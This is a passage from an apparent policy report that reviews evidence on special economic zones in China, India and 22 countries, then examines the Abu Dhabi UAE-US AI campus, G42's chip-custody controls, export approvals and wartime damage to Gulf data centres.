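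### Measuring the effect of a zone

Suppose a town with 1,000 jobs gets a zone and has 1,500 jobs four years later. A similar town without a zone goes from 1,000 jobs to 1,200. Judging by the second town, the first would have gained about 200 jobs anyway, so the estimated effect of the zone is 500 − 200 = 300 jobs. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another. The subtraction removes the effects of either town's fixed advantages, such as a harbour, and of a national boom that helps both equally.

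The estimate is right only if the two towns would have grown equally without the zone. That is unlikely, because governments tend to put zones where success is already likely. *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019) reports that China's central government chose cities for its early zones because of their good location, industry and skilled workers. *Special Economic Zones in India* (Jenkins, Kennedy and colleagues) finds that most of India's zones are in relatively advanced districts of a few states. If the first town got its zone because a motorway was about to open there, the estimate would wrongly count jobs created by the motorway as an effect of the zone.

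This selection problem can make a useless policy look effective. Burge and Wu (2017) found that the Chinese provinces with the most foreign investment also did the most to promote it, but they found little evidence that the promotion caused the investment. Firms also choose their own locations. Koster, Cheng and Van Oort (2019), in *Place-based policies, firm productivity, and displacement effects*, had to allow for productive companies moving into Shenzhen's science parks, which would make even a badly chosen park look good. Researchers usually check whether places with and without zones grew at the same rate before the zones opened. This check cannot rule out other changes that happen at the same time as the zone, such as a motorway opening that year.

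Relocation causes a different error. Suppose each town would have gained 300 jobs without the zone, and the zone brings the first town another 200, 100 of them with firms that move from the second. The first town then has 1,500 jobs and the second 1,200, as before. The method again gives an effect of 300 jobs, but the zone created only 100.

### China: large gains, smaller in later zones

*The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compares Chinese municipalities that got a zone early with those that got one later. *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang, 2019), a summary, reports that a municipality's own zones raised its foreign investment per person by 112 per cent, while zones in neighbouring municipalities drew 33 per cent away. Zones therefore created more investment than they moved. They also raised the annual growth of productivity, the output from given labour and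 capital, by 1.6 percentage points. Later zones brought smaller benefits and more relocation.

The main threat to these results is that the cities that got zones early had better roads, ports, telephone networks and banks. The calculation removes the effect of a port that was there all along only if that effect stays the same. Ports became more valuable as China opened to trade, so port cities would have grown faster even without zones. The later cities also stopped being a clean comparison once they had zones of their own.

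Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, in *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, followed 276 cities and prefectures from 1988 to 2010. A zone approved by the central government was associated with about 20 per cent higher GDP, but not with permanently faster growth. The same was true in inland provinces alone, so the rich coastal cities cannot explain all of it. A host should therefore expect a one-time rise in GDP from a zone.

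Lu and her colleagues made a much finer comparison. They studied zones that provincial governments founded in 2006, partly because officials were by then less selective about sites. Using censuses of all Chinese manufacturers in 2004 and 2008, they compared 3,963 villages inside new zones with 55,986 villages outside them in the same counties. They also compared firms just inside and just outside a zone's boundary, within a kilometre of it, where land and roads should be similar.

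After two years, the zone villages had about 78 per cent more capital, 41 per cent more jobs and 64 per cent more output than the comparison suggested they would have had without the zones. The paper reports these gains as differences in logarithms (58, 35 and 49 per cent), which understate large increases. More than four fifths of each gain came from firms opening and closing, and existing firms changed little. The estimated productivity gain in the paper's breakdown, 1.5 per cent, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

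Lu and colleagues found little sign that the zones had drawn economic activity away from nearby villages. But their study covers only the first two years, and their method would miss a firm that would otherwise have opened in another province. Wang concedes that some of the new firms may have chosen the zone over a site elsewhere.

Lu and colleagues' estimate of costs and benefits is less convincing. They put the extra profits and wages over three years at $22.6 billion and the lost corporate tax at $7 billion, a net benefit of $15.6 billion. The costs leave out cheap land and new infrastructure, although they report that city governments mostly built zones on rural land taken at below-market prices. The benefits include workers' full pay. Total wages rose by about 19 per cent but pay rates by only 2.9 per cent, so most of the increase went to additional workers, many of whom would have earned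 something elsewhere.

### India: more jobs, but no clear gain in productivity

Most of India's zones date from after 2005, and researchers disagree more about their effects. *Place-based Policies, Structural Change and Female Labor* (Gallé, Overbeck and colleagues, 2022) matched a census of all Indian firms to the locations of zones founded between 2005 and 2013. Manufacturing and service jobs increased in the zones and up to 10 kilometres away, while farm employment fell, so some of these jobs probably went to former farm workers.

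Hyun and Ravi (2018), in *Place-based Development*, used satellite images and surveys to compare places whose zones opened at different times. They found more economic activity across areas several times the size of the zones, and a shift from informal work to registered firms. Better-paid and more skilled workers gained the most. In both studies, the advanced districts that got the zones might have been growing faster anyway.

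The results for productivity are worse. Görg and Mulyukova's working paper, *Place-Based Policies and Agglomeration Economies*, found that productivity grew more slowly in firms inside the zones and that nearby firms did not benefit. The journal version, *Place-based policies and firm performance* (2024), reports no discernible gain, with slower growth particularly in government-owned zones. The change from a negative effect to none suggests that the result depends on details of the method. Both versions correct only for recorded differences between firms, which usually exclude factors such as political connections.

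These findings are compatible because a zone can attract firms and jobs without making any firm more efficient. A government that wants jobs may be satisfied with that. Alkon's *Do special economic zones induce developmental spillovers?* (2018) argues that local development is a neglected measure of the success of India's zones, which several states promoted despite accusations of land grabbing. VoxDev's *Special economic zones in Africa* includes the study in the mixed evidence on India, and attributes the mixed results to land and governance problems and weak links to the rest of the economy.

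### Night lights in 22 countries

Studies within one country cannot show how much a zone depends on national conditions, because all the zones share the same courts, currency and army. Researchers have to compare countries to learn this, but few zones publish comparable figures. *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) therefore uses satellite images from 2007 and 2012 to measure how brightly 346 zones in 22 countries shone at night. Where data on jobs and firms were available, brighter zones generally had more of both.

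The average zone became 14.7 per cent brighter in five years, but the median zone became only 2.8 per cent brighter, because a few fast-growing zones raised the average. Zones grew about as fast as the countries around them, with only 65 of the 346 growing clearly faster and about a quarter clearly more slowly. In Kenya and Ghana the zones grew strongly but still lagged behind the national economy, and in South Africa and Lesotho they barely grew. This fits Wang's remark that successes in East Asia and Latin America have been hard to repeat in Africa.

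Frick and colleagues then fitted an equation relating each zone's growth to its features, incentives and country. Zones grew faster if they were larger, closer to the country's biggest city, near large foreign markets, in countries with more industry, or in poorer regions. Growth over the five years was three or four percentage points lower for every ten years a zone had been open. Tax exemptions were associated with slower growth in poor countries and faster growth in countries where income per person was above about $5,100.

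Neither the rule of law nor a country's ranking for ease of doing business made a measurable difference to zone growth. This is only weak evidence that a zone can do well in an unstable or badly governed country, because the estimates are imprecise. Depending on which other variables the equation includes, zones in a country with one more point on the rule-of-law index grew between 1.5 percentage points more and 4.7 points less over five years, with a margin of error of more than seven points either way. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit from good courts.

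The equation may also understate the benefit of good courts because it holds constant a country's income, industry and growth, all of which good courts may improve. If courts help zones mainly by making the whole country more industrial, their benefit appears as an effect of industry. The sample also contains only zones of at least 50 hectares that were already open, so it leaves out any that investors avoided entirely. A five-year average cannot reflect a later political reversal, such as Honduras's repeal of its self-governing zones.

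The night-light scale stops at 63, so a zone that was already bright in 2007 could show little growth. The period also includes the financial crisis, which sharply reduced exports and may have made zones look worse than usual relative to their national economies.

An earlier comparison by Farole, co-editor of the World Bank's 2011 volume on zones, suggests the opposite. According to Frick and colleagues, he found a strong link between a zone's results and the national business climate, and none between tax holidays and growth in jobs or exports. His sample had only 49 to 77 zones, and countries with a good business climate also tend to be richer and better connected. But he measured jobs and exports, which are closer than night lights to what governments want from a zone. Neither study can settle the question, because neither has data on the same zones before and after their country's institutions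 change.

### Why governments run zones badly

*The political economy of special economic zones* (Moberg, 2014) attributes such uneven results to two problems inside government. Officials often lack the knowledge to choose the right place, industry and incentives. Even if they know what would work, they may prefer an alternative, such as a zone that rewards allies or brings in bribes. Companies meanwhile put their effort into winning privileges instead of customers, which economists call rent-seeking. Moberg argues that zones promote growth if institutions limit both problems, but that they otherwise waste resources.

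Some of the statistics fit her account. International guides recommend a single office for all permits, a customs post on site and an independent regulator, but Frick and colleagues found no measurable link between any of these and growth. The recommendations may be wrong, or some of the offices may exist only on paper, as Frick and colleagues suspect. The slower productivity growth in India's publicly owned zones also suggests poor incentives. But across the 22 countries, public and private zones did about equally well.

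The theory is hard to test because people can easily infer that a country had the right institutions from the success of its zone. A fair test would have to rate the institutions before the zone opened. Moberg's account is still useful for spotting trouble in advance. An official who decides where a gigawatt of power goes has a valuable favour to sell, and a data centre that creates few jobs has few local employees who would notice a corrupt deal.

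Her account weakens the case for using zones to remedy bad government, because the same government chooses the site, appoints the managers and grants the privileges. A president who wants a share of the profits can demand it inside the zone as well as outside.

### Shenzhen and the spread of reform

The best-known argument for zones in a country with poor institutions is based on Shenzhen, whose greatest success, on this view, was to change the rules in the rest of China. According to a summary of Moberg's later book, posted by the economist Cowen (2017), zones can move a whole country from rent-seeking towards open markets, but they may also distract politicians from more effective reforms.

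Lu and colleagues describe how this worked in China. The government began in 1979 with four zones in remote southern cities, when the country had virtually no foreign investment. Investors in the zones got better protection of property and lower taxes. Policy elsewhere hardly changed at first, so few people lost from the experiment and few opposed it. Officials also wanted their zones to succeed because promotion depended on results. Fourteen more coastal cities opened to foreign investors in 1984, and governments founded 559 zones across the country between 1992 and 1999.

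If reform did spread in this way, difference-in-differences understates what the early zones achieved, because it compares zone cities with the rest of China, which was improving partly by following the zones' example. The weaker results of later zones may also reflect the early zones' success, since by the 2000s the rules outside had caught up and a new zone had less to offer.

But the order of events doesn't prove that the zones caused the wider reform. China's leaders had already decided to open the economy, and might have extended the reforms even if Shenzhen had done less well. Shenzhen also borders Hong Kong, which gave it investors, managers and a port that almost no other site could match. Researchers can't separate these causes by studying one country's history. None of the thousands of zones founded since has repeated Shenzhen's success.

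A compute zone has fewer policies that could be extended to the rest of the country than an ordinary zone does. China's government could extend Shenzhen's rules to other cities whenever it wanted, but a host state cannot extend an American export licence that names one company. Nor can it extend priority for electricity to everyone, because priority only helps a user if others lack it. Security standards and inspection methods are more promising, because a government could try them in one zone and then require them of every large data centre.

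### A large gain can still leave a weak zone

Wang argues that zones do the most good where institutions are poor. In her view, Chinese zones brought large net benefits because they offered property protection that was missing elsewhere in the country. In the United States and Europe, where markets already work well and workers and capital move easily, a zone mostly relocates economic activity. Her argument is the most direct support in the economic literature for the idea that zones can make up for weak institutions around them.

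Her evidence also fits other explanations. Early Chinese zones could have outperformed later ones because they gained from the poor rules around them, but they were also in better-equipped cities and had fewer rivals. Lu and colleagues found no clear difference between zones with good and poor access to roads, ports and markets, which suggests that a zone can overcome a bad location. But poor access is a different problem from poor courts, and the margin of error allows for a difference in output of well over 10 per cent.

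More importantly, a zone can make a large difference and still attract much less investment than a zone elsewhere. Suppose a district in a badly governed country attracts $1 billion of investment without a zone and $3 billion with one, while a district in a well-governed country attracts $8 billion without and $9 billion with. The zone adds twice as much in the first country, so its government was right to create it, but an investor comparing the two zones would still probably choose the second. Studies that measure a zone's effect can show whether the government was right to create it, but the claim that a good zone does equally well anywhere is about how zones in different countries compare for an investor.

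China in 1980 was also weak only in the legal protection it gave private owners. Its government controlled its territory, could build roads and power stations, and stayed in office long enough to keep its promises. China's success therefore provides some evidence about zones under a strong state with bad commercial law, but almost none about zones under a government that may fall or cannot defend its airspace.

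Overall, the studies support the view that zones depend on the markets, cities and existing industry around them. They are inconclusive about the rule of law and barely address war and political upheaval. Judging by China, a zone can replace a bad rule if the government is willing to suspend it.

### What carries over to data centres

The factories in these studies employed many people and sold physical goods. A training cluster does neither, so some of the findings apply to it poorly or not at all.

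| Finding in ordinary zones | Likely reason | Relevance to a training site |
|---|---|---|
| Zones in poorer regions grew faster | Lower wages | Low, because few people work there |
| Zones near the largest city and large markets grew faster | Customers and recruits | Low for training, higher for inference |
| Zones in industrial countries grew faster | Suppliers and skilled workers | Moderate, mainly for the grid and repairs |
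| An electricity substation on site made no measurable difference | Many factories can manage with the ordinary grid | Misleading, because power is the main constraint |
| The rule of law made no measurable difference | Simple factories can leave fairly cheaply | Doubtful, because buildings and power plants cannot leave |

The last row matters most for an unstable host country. Frick and colleagues suggest that institutions may matter less for simple factories than for more complex production. A clothing manufacturer can ship its sewing machines to another country, but the owner of a gigawatt data centre can at best take the chips, and may need an American licence to do so.

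One result offers weak support for putting data centres in zones. Lu and colleagues found that industries using a lot of capital per worker gained more from the zones than others did, with about 11 per cent more investment and output. The margin of error includes no difference at all, and they attribute the result to Chinese subsidies for capital. A data centre also uses far more capital per worker than the industries they studied. Even with 5,000 permanent staff, a 5 GW cluster costing $250 billion would have $50 million of capital per job. The data centres in Guizhou, an inland Chinese province, are a closer comparison than any factory.

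Averages are also less useful when a zone has only one or two operators. The Chinese results come from thousands of villages, where one firm's failure hardly mattered. If the only operator in a compute zone loses its chip supply, the whole zone fails. A planner therefore needs to know how often zones fail completely, which a study of surviving zones cannot show.

While advanced chips are scarce, most of the chips that go to a zone would otherwise have gone to another site, so the zone adds little to the world's computing capacity. An economist would count this relocation against the zone. But for a government that wants to control training, the purpose of the policy is to move clusters from unsupervised sites to supervised ones, even if that creates no new capacity.

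Growth can be a bad sign where control is the aim, since a zone that accepts every tenant will fill up faster than one that screens them. In the 22-country study, zones that required foreign ownership grew over 40 percentage points less in five years than those that did not. That estimate is too imprecise to rely on, and ownership rules differ from security rules, but the result is consistent with entry rules deterring firms.

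These studies usually measure growth and development. The most recent, *Special economic zones and innovation in developing and emerging economies* (2026), adds innovation but, like the others, does not measure control. Recorded thefts would not be a reliable measure of control, because a zone with no recorded thefts may have excellent guards or may be poor at detecting theft.

The attack teams that IFP proposes could provide a better measure of security. If the same team tested data centres before and after they joined a zone, and tested similar sites outside it over the same period, a government could use difference-in-differences to estimate the zone's effect on security. The government would have to choose the comparison sites before the zone opened and keep the test dates secret from the operators.

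## Case: the Abu Dhabi campus and its controls

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is the largest compute zone under construction outside the United States, and no security test of it has been published. Almost everything known about its controls comes from G42, the Emirati company building it, or from the Emirati and American governments, which both want it to succeed. The campus differs from an ordinary industrial site mainly because its American chips came with conditions, which the US government has changed since construction began.

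### Owners, operators and tenants

Donald Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), powered by nuclear, solar and gas. American cloud companies would use them to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population. The plan is for inference at least as much as for training, since a training cluster doesn't need to be near users.

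G42's shareholders include the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American investment firm Silver Lake, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The builder is therefore hard to separate from the host state, and American officials who raise concerns about G42 with the Emirati security services may be raising them with the company's chairman.

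The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that Khazna, a G42 company, is developing. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi to host 5-gigawatt AI campus*, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, with Cisco supplying the networking, Nvidia providing its GB300 systems, and SoftBank investing. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026) applies the Emirati AI minister's cost estimate of more than $30 billion to the whole 5 GW, whereas NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* applies it to the first gigawatt. The second reading is more plausible, but Nvidia's chief executive quotes $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so even that budget probably leaves out some of the chips.

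The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that the computing capacity was reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. By October G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). OpenAI and Oracle would thus control the machines day to day on a site G42 owns, which makes it harder for G42 to misuse them unnoticed. G42 also buys chips for its own clusters, where there is no American operator to notice misuse.

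Running at 5 GW all year, the campus would increase the UAE's electricity consumption by about a quarter. It would use 43.8 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the roughly 173 that the country consumed in 2025 according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). State companies are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, that should deliver 1 GW around the clock. The same group of state-backed companies plans the power stations, the power lines and much of the demand, so the UAE already has the kind of coordination that American and European zone proposals try to achieve by law.

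### How much is running

In May 2025 the Emirati ambassador to Washington promised 200 MW in 2026 (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025). G42 expected the full gigawatt within three years of October 2025 (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). Early in 2026 the contractor ALEC reported that the building structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the ambassador said the first 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

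Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Emirati officials then promised a larger first phase, of 500 MW, before the end of the year. They may have been counting campus buildings that are not part of Stargate, but they did not explain the change. Reuters was still reporting 200 MW in September, and The National reported in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

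No public report confirms that any of the 200 MW was running by early December 2026. G42 could still meet the target in the last weeks of the year, and satellite images showed construction continuing in the summer despite the war with Iran. But nobody can judge how the cluster's controls perform at full size until it opens.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs its American chips under a compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. The system grew out of a $1.5 billion partnership that Microsoft and G42 announced in April 2024, which rested on an "intergovernmental assurance agreement". According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, this agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud business Core42, says that the UAE signed the agreement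 and that the compliance system followed from it, with advice from the American government and Microsoft (The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026)). Neither account gives the clauses or the penalties, so it is unclear from them whether Washington could enforce the standards itself or would have to rely on Microsoft.

G42 lists the system's controls in its announcement. Physical controls restrict who can reach the machines. Al Kaissi describes their main purpose as preventing diversion, which means removing chips or sending them elsewhere. Logical controls restrict who can log in, which matters more for stopping a barred company from using the chips from abroad. G42 also screens its staff, requires authorisation for access, and continuously monitors and logs activity. It keeps the regulated machines separate from the rest of its business, so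 employees and customers who can use an ordinary G42 service do not automatically have access to them.

G42 says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security controls. Operators choose controls from the catalogue according to the protection they need, and following its principles is a looser claim than passing an assessment against a fixed set of controls. G42 doesn't say in its announcement which of RAND's five security levels the system would reach. A site with every feature on G42's list could be at SL2, which should stop ordinary professional hackers, or at SL4, which should stop state hackers.

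The two governments promised to strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which establish who a tenant is and who owns it. The New Arab's *US UAE multi billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised* reports that two people familiar with the negotiations expected Washington to ban Chinese technology on the campus and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals. Neither government has published the final rules on these points. The published controls are meant to stop barred users and, to a lesser extent, theft, and do not limit what an approved tenant may train.

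There is better evidence that the system exists than that it works. The US State Department called it "already operational" in an April 2026 statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). American officials had dealt with G42 for two years by then and were in a position to know, but they were also promoting the partnership. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. Neither an independent audit of the system nor the name of an auditor has been made public.

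Two related documents do not fill this gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *G42 Cloud* (2022) records an outside certification of G42's general cloud service, but it dates from two years before the agreement that led to the new system. G42 (2025) promised independent audits under its safety framework for advanced models, but that framework covers dangerous capabilities, not the custody of chips. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* argues that customers should ask for administrator lists, service logs and records of who holds the encryption keys, rather than accept a list of famous partners; an export-control agency has at least as much reason to ask for this evidence.

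### The common operating picture

In February 2026 G42 announced an addition to the system, a "common operating picture" of its American chips. This is a military term for a display that lets several commanders see the same situation. G42's version would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

The first component is a location check, but G42 doesn't describe how it works. If the check times the chips' replies, one server would be enough for a single campus. In September Reuters reported that the UAE was reworking the plan into a network of sites after Iranian attacks, and each site would need its own server.

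The second component is cryptographic tracking of the work. G42 intends to follow computing use at the level of the "token", and the UAE Embassy claims that the system tracks every token and workload. In a language model a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. If that is what G42 means, its records could reveal the size of a training run, because training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

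6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

slightly more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An official would need to know the number of weights as well, and G42 doesn't mention recording it. "Token" can also mean a digital pass that authorises a job, in which case the records would show who ran something but not how large it was.

Digital signatures can make such records hard to falsify afterwards, because they reveal any change made to an entry since the machine signed it. They cannot prove that the machine recorded every job or that the customer named in an entry is the real one, so somebody has to check the machine and the customer.

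Public descriptions of what Americans would see differ widely. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency", as Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026). G42 offers "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean a live screen in Washington or a report on request. Nobody has said publicly whether an American agency would have its own sensors or keys, or would see only what G42's software sends.

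Helberg also limited his description to clusters that G42 owns and uses. Under the draft chip deal of 2025, four fifths of the chips would go to American companies. Stargate doesn't clearly belong to either group, since G42 builds it and OpenAI and Oracle run it. An operating picture that covered only G42's own clusters could omit most of the campus.

The project is also at an early stage. G42 announced only an intention in February, and the State Department said the company and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea in the spring. A UAE Embassy page that also mentions events of July 2026 describes a pilot. No published test shows that the location checks or the tracking work on a large cluster.

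### Chips promised, approved and delivered

The draft agreement of May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would have received 100,000 a year and American companies the rest.

| Date | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 500,000 a year for the UAE, 100,000 of them for G42 | Draft agreement |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for G42 | Approved with conditions |
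| May 2026 | A "first batch", number not published | Delivered |
| July 2026 | No licence needed for G42 until April 2027 | Approved in general |
| December 2026 | No published total | Unknown |

If the draft had taken effect on schedule, G42 would have been entitled to 200,000 chips by the end of 2026. Before July, Washington had announced approval for 35,000, or 17.5 per cent of that. At most 35,000 were delivered, and neither government has disclosed the actual number. American companies needed separate licences. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported approvals for exports to the UAE worth several billion dollars, but did not give the number of chips.

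Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100 MW data centre. The first 200 MW of Stargate would therefore take about 70,000, and the 1.5 million chips planned over three years in the draft would need about 4.3 GW, nearly the whole campus. The chips approved for G42 alone could have filled half of the first phase. The chips and the buildings were planned to match, so a long delay in either makes the other less useful.

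Even the smaller shipment matters for control, because G42 could train a very large model on its 35,000 chips if it had the staff and data. According to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), G42's share over the life of the deal would have been equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. Spread over 300,000 chips, that is at least 3.3 H100s per chip, so 35,000 chips would be equivalent to about 117,000 H100s. Running for 60 days at 40 per cent of capacity, they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the reporting threshold in the American order of 2023.

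In 2025 the main causes of the delay were in Washington. The parties had not agreed on security controls, members of both parties in Congress objected to the UAE's ties with China, and the Commerce Department reportedly held back licences until the Emiratis fulfilled their investment pledges. The draft had required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one at home. When the department approved the 35,000 chips in November, it made the sale conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that its export-control bureau was still discussing with the company (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). From March 2026 the war also slowed construction and disrupted shipping. The security conditions explain only part of the delay, because a host that had met all of them would still have had to settle the investments.

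### The case for the arrangement

Supporters argue that the United States sees more of G42's computing than it would if it had refused to sell. American companies would run much of the campus, their engineers would notice much that an inspector might miss, and G42's dependence on the next shipment gives it a reason to follow the rules. Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar argument against the stricter rules of the Biden years, warning that allies would turn to China for their chips. This is a strong argument against a total ban but a weaker defence of selling without conditions, because Washington could have kept the conditions while still selling, as it did in November 2025. It also assumes that China could have supplied comparable chips in similar numbers.

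The arrangement might also serve as a model. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals of November 2025 as a regulatory precedent. G42 wants other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that cooperate on chips, AI and minerals, to copy its operating picture. With a shared design, each host would not have to negotiate its own, and inspectors could learn a single system.

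But other governments will also notice that the UAE obtained licence-free access for G42 in July 2026, when the operating picture was at most a pilot, and that the official explanation emphasised the UAE's support in the war. The Saudi government could reasonably conclude that military help secures access faster than good monitoring does. G42's system will be a convincing model only if Washington requires something similar for later approvals.

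### China and the missing conditions

The oldest objection concerns G42's links with China. Just Security mentions G42's reported ties to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and American intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with Beijing. In *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE's Role in Terrorist War on Iran*, the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, which is hostile to the deal, cites a POLITICO report that Commerce Department staff had warned of G42's earlier dependence on Huawei infrastructure and of systems open to third parties. Kayhan's hostility is a reason to treat its account with caution, but the concern fits what others have reported.

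G42's chief executive answers that the company spent over two years proving itself a reliable partner. Helberg told Congress that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions, and that such concerns arise with most partners, including Canada. The company's reply is partly fair, since a company can change its suppliers, but old equipment, old contracts and former colleagues can outlast a change of policy. Only an inspection of the current network and staff records could show whether they have, and it would have to be independent to persuade anyone who already doubts G42.

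The July rule made this more pressing. Just Security argues that it dropped the security conditions on new shipments, including the limits on Chinese companies' remote access. Al Kaissi replied that the idea of G42 relaxing its security as a result "makes no sense and is inaccurate", and that the company would keep the system it had designed. Both claims can be true, since G42 may well keep its controls, but for new chips it would do so by choice or under agreements that outsiders cannot read. The November rule on rented computing has since weakened the remote-access part of the criticism.

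The American government still has one source of leverage, because G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless the company becomes American or Washington renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a clause. It suggests that G42 might change its registration, be sold, or put its sensitive business under a separate board. A sale would give Washington more legal authority over the operator, but the UAE would lose the national champion for which it built the campus. The Emiratis therefore have good reason to look for the mildest option.

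### The Trump family's business with G42's chairman

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the company that received the chips. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Democrats called the investment a major conflict of interest.

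The White House denies any conflict of interest, and officials point to the UAE's part in the war. Some of the history supports them. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration, and ten months after the investment, G42 had approval for only about a third of one year's allotment under the draft deal. If the investment was meant to buy quick access, it had achieved little by then. It could still have influenced US decisions, particularly the much larger concession in July, but the public record doesn't settle whether it did.

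The suspicion damages a zone even if it is wrong, because a future president or Congress could treat the approvals as a favour to a business partner and reopen them. Just Security expects the arrangement to be vulnerable to a change of leadership. G42 would then need evidence that its access rested on good controls, and a public record of passed inspections would be much stronger evidence than praise from the officials who approved the deal.

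### Checking what the operator reports

The controls still depend heavily on G42's own account of them. G42 keeps the logs, screens the staff and would run the software behind the operating picture. The promised audits, the American companies on site and the American export control officer stationed in the country are real safeguards, but the companies are also G42's business partners, and one officer cannot watch clusters of this size.

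Some of the missing evidence would be easy to obtain. If 1 per cent of G42's 35,000 chips had disappeared, a random check of 300 would probably reveal the loss. A small team could do the check in days, without seeing a tenant's code or weights. Testing whether hackers could get in would take longer and require an attack team that G42 did not choose.

Two people told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. This location may make outside inspections harder to arrange, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres beside military sites. American inspectors should have little trouble getting in, but inspectors from a rival state or an international body would probably find it harder.

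Secrecy is easier to defend for floor plans and guard rotas, which would help an attacker, than for the number of chips delivered, the auditor's name and the date of the last inspection, which would not help much. Both governments could publish those last three facts before Washington decides on G42's renewal in April.

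## Case: war damage to Gulf data centres and what it does to costs

The Abu Dhabi campus has been within range of the fighting since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It still has state money and a coordinated power supply, so the war tests how much a site with those advantages depends on peace around it. The data centres known to have been damaged were ordinary commercial sites belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), so the damage is evidence about building in the Gulf but not about any zone's controls.

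### From "several hours" to permanent loss

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Accounts differ on whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site. Amazon said only that a drone had hit close by. Its statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), listed structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

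Amazon repeatedly lengthened its estimate of how long recovery would take. It first said that restoring connections would take several hours, then expected recovery to take at least a day after the damage spread, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By 30 April, it expected recovery to take several months and had stopped billing customers in the UAE region, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By then, Amazon had lost a second group of data centres in Bahrain, which took its whole operation there offline.

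A few days before the two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, a general of Iran's Revolutionary Guard published satellite pictures of the Stargate UAE campus with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", according to Responsible Statecraft. By 10 July Donald Trump had declared the ceasefire over, and Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain data centres again that month. Iranian state media claimed that the attack had destroyed the site. Amazon's later notice dates the Bahrain outage to April, so it is unclear how much the July attack added.

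On 15 September Amazon gave up trying to restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones. Most customers had already moved. Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE but has not published a completion date, and it promises an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

The war remains unresolved. Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, Iran is trying to control shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the US navy is escorting tankers and blockading Iranian ports, and Qatar is trying to restart negotiations.

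### Three backups within 100 kilometres

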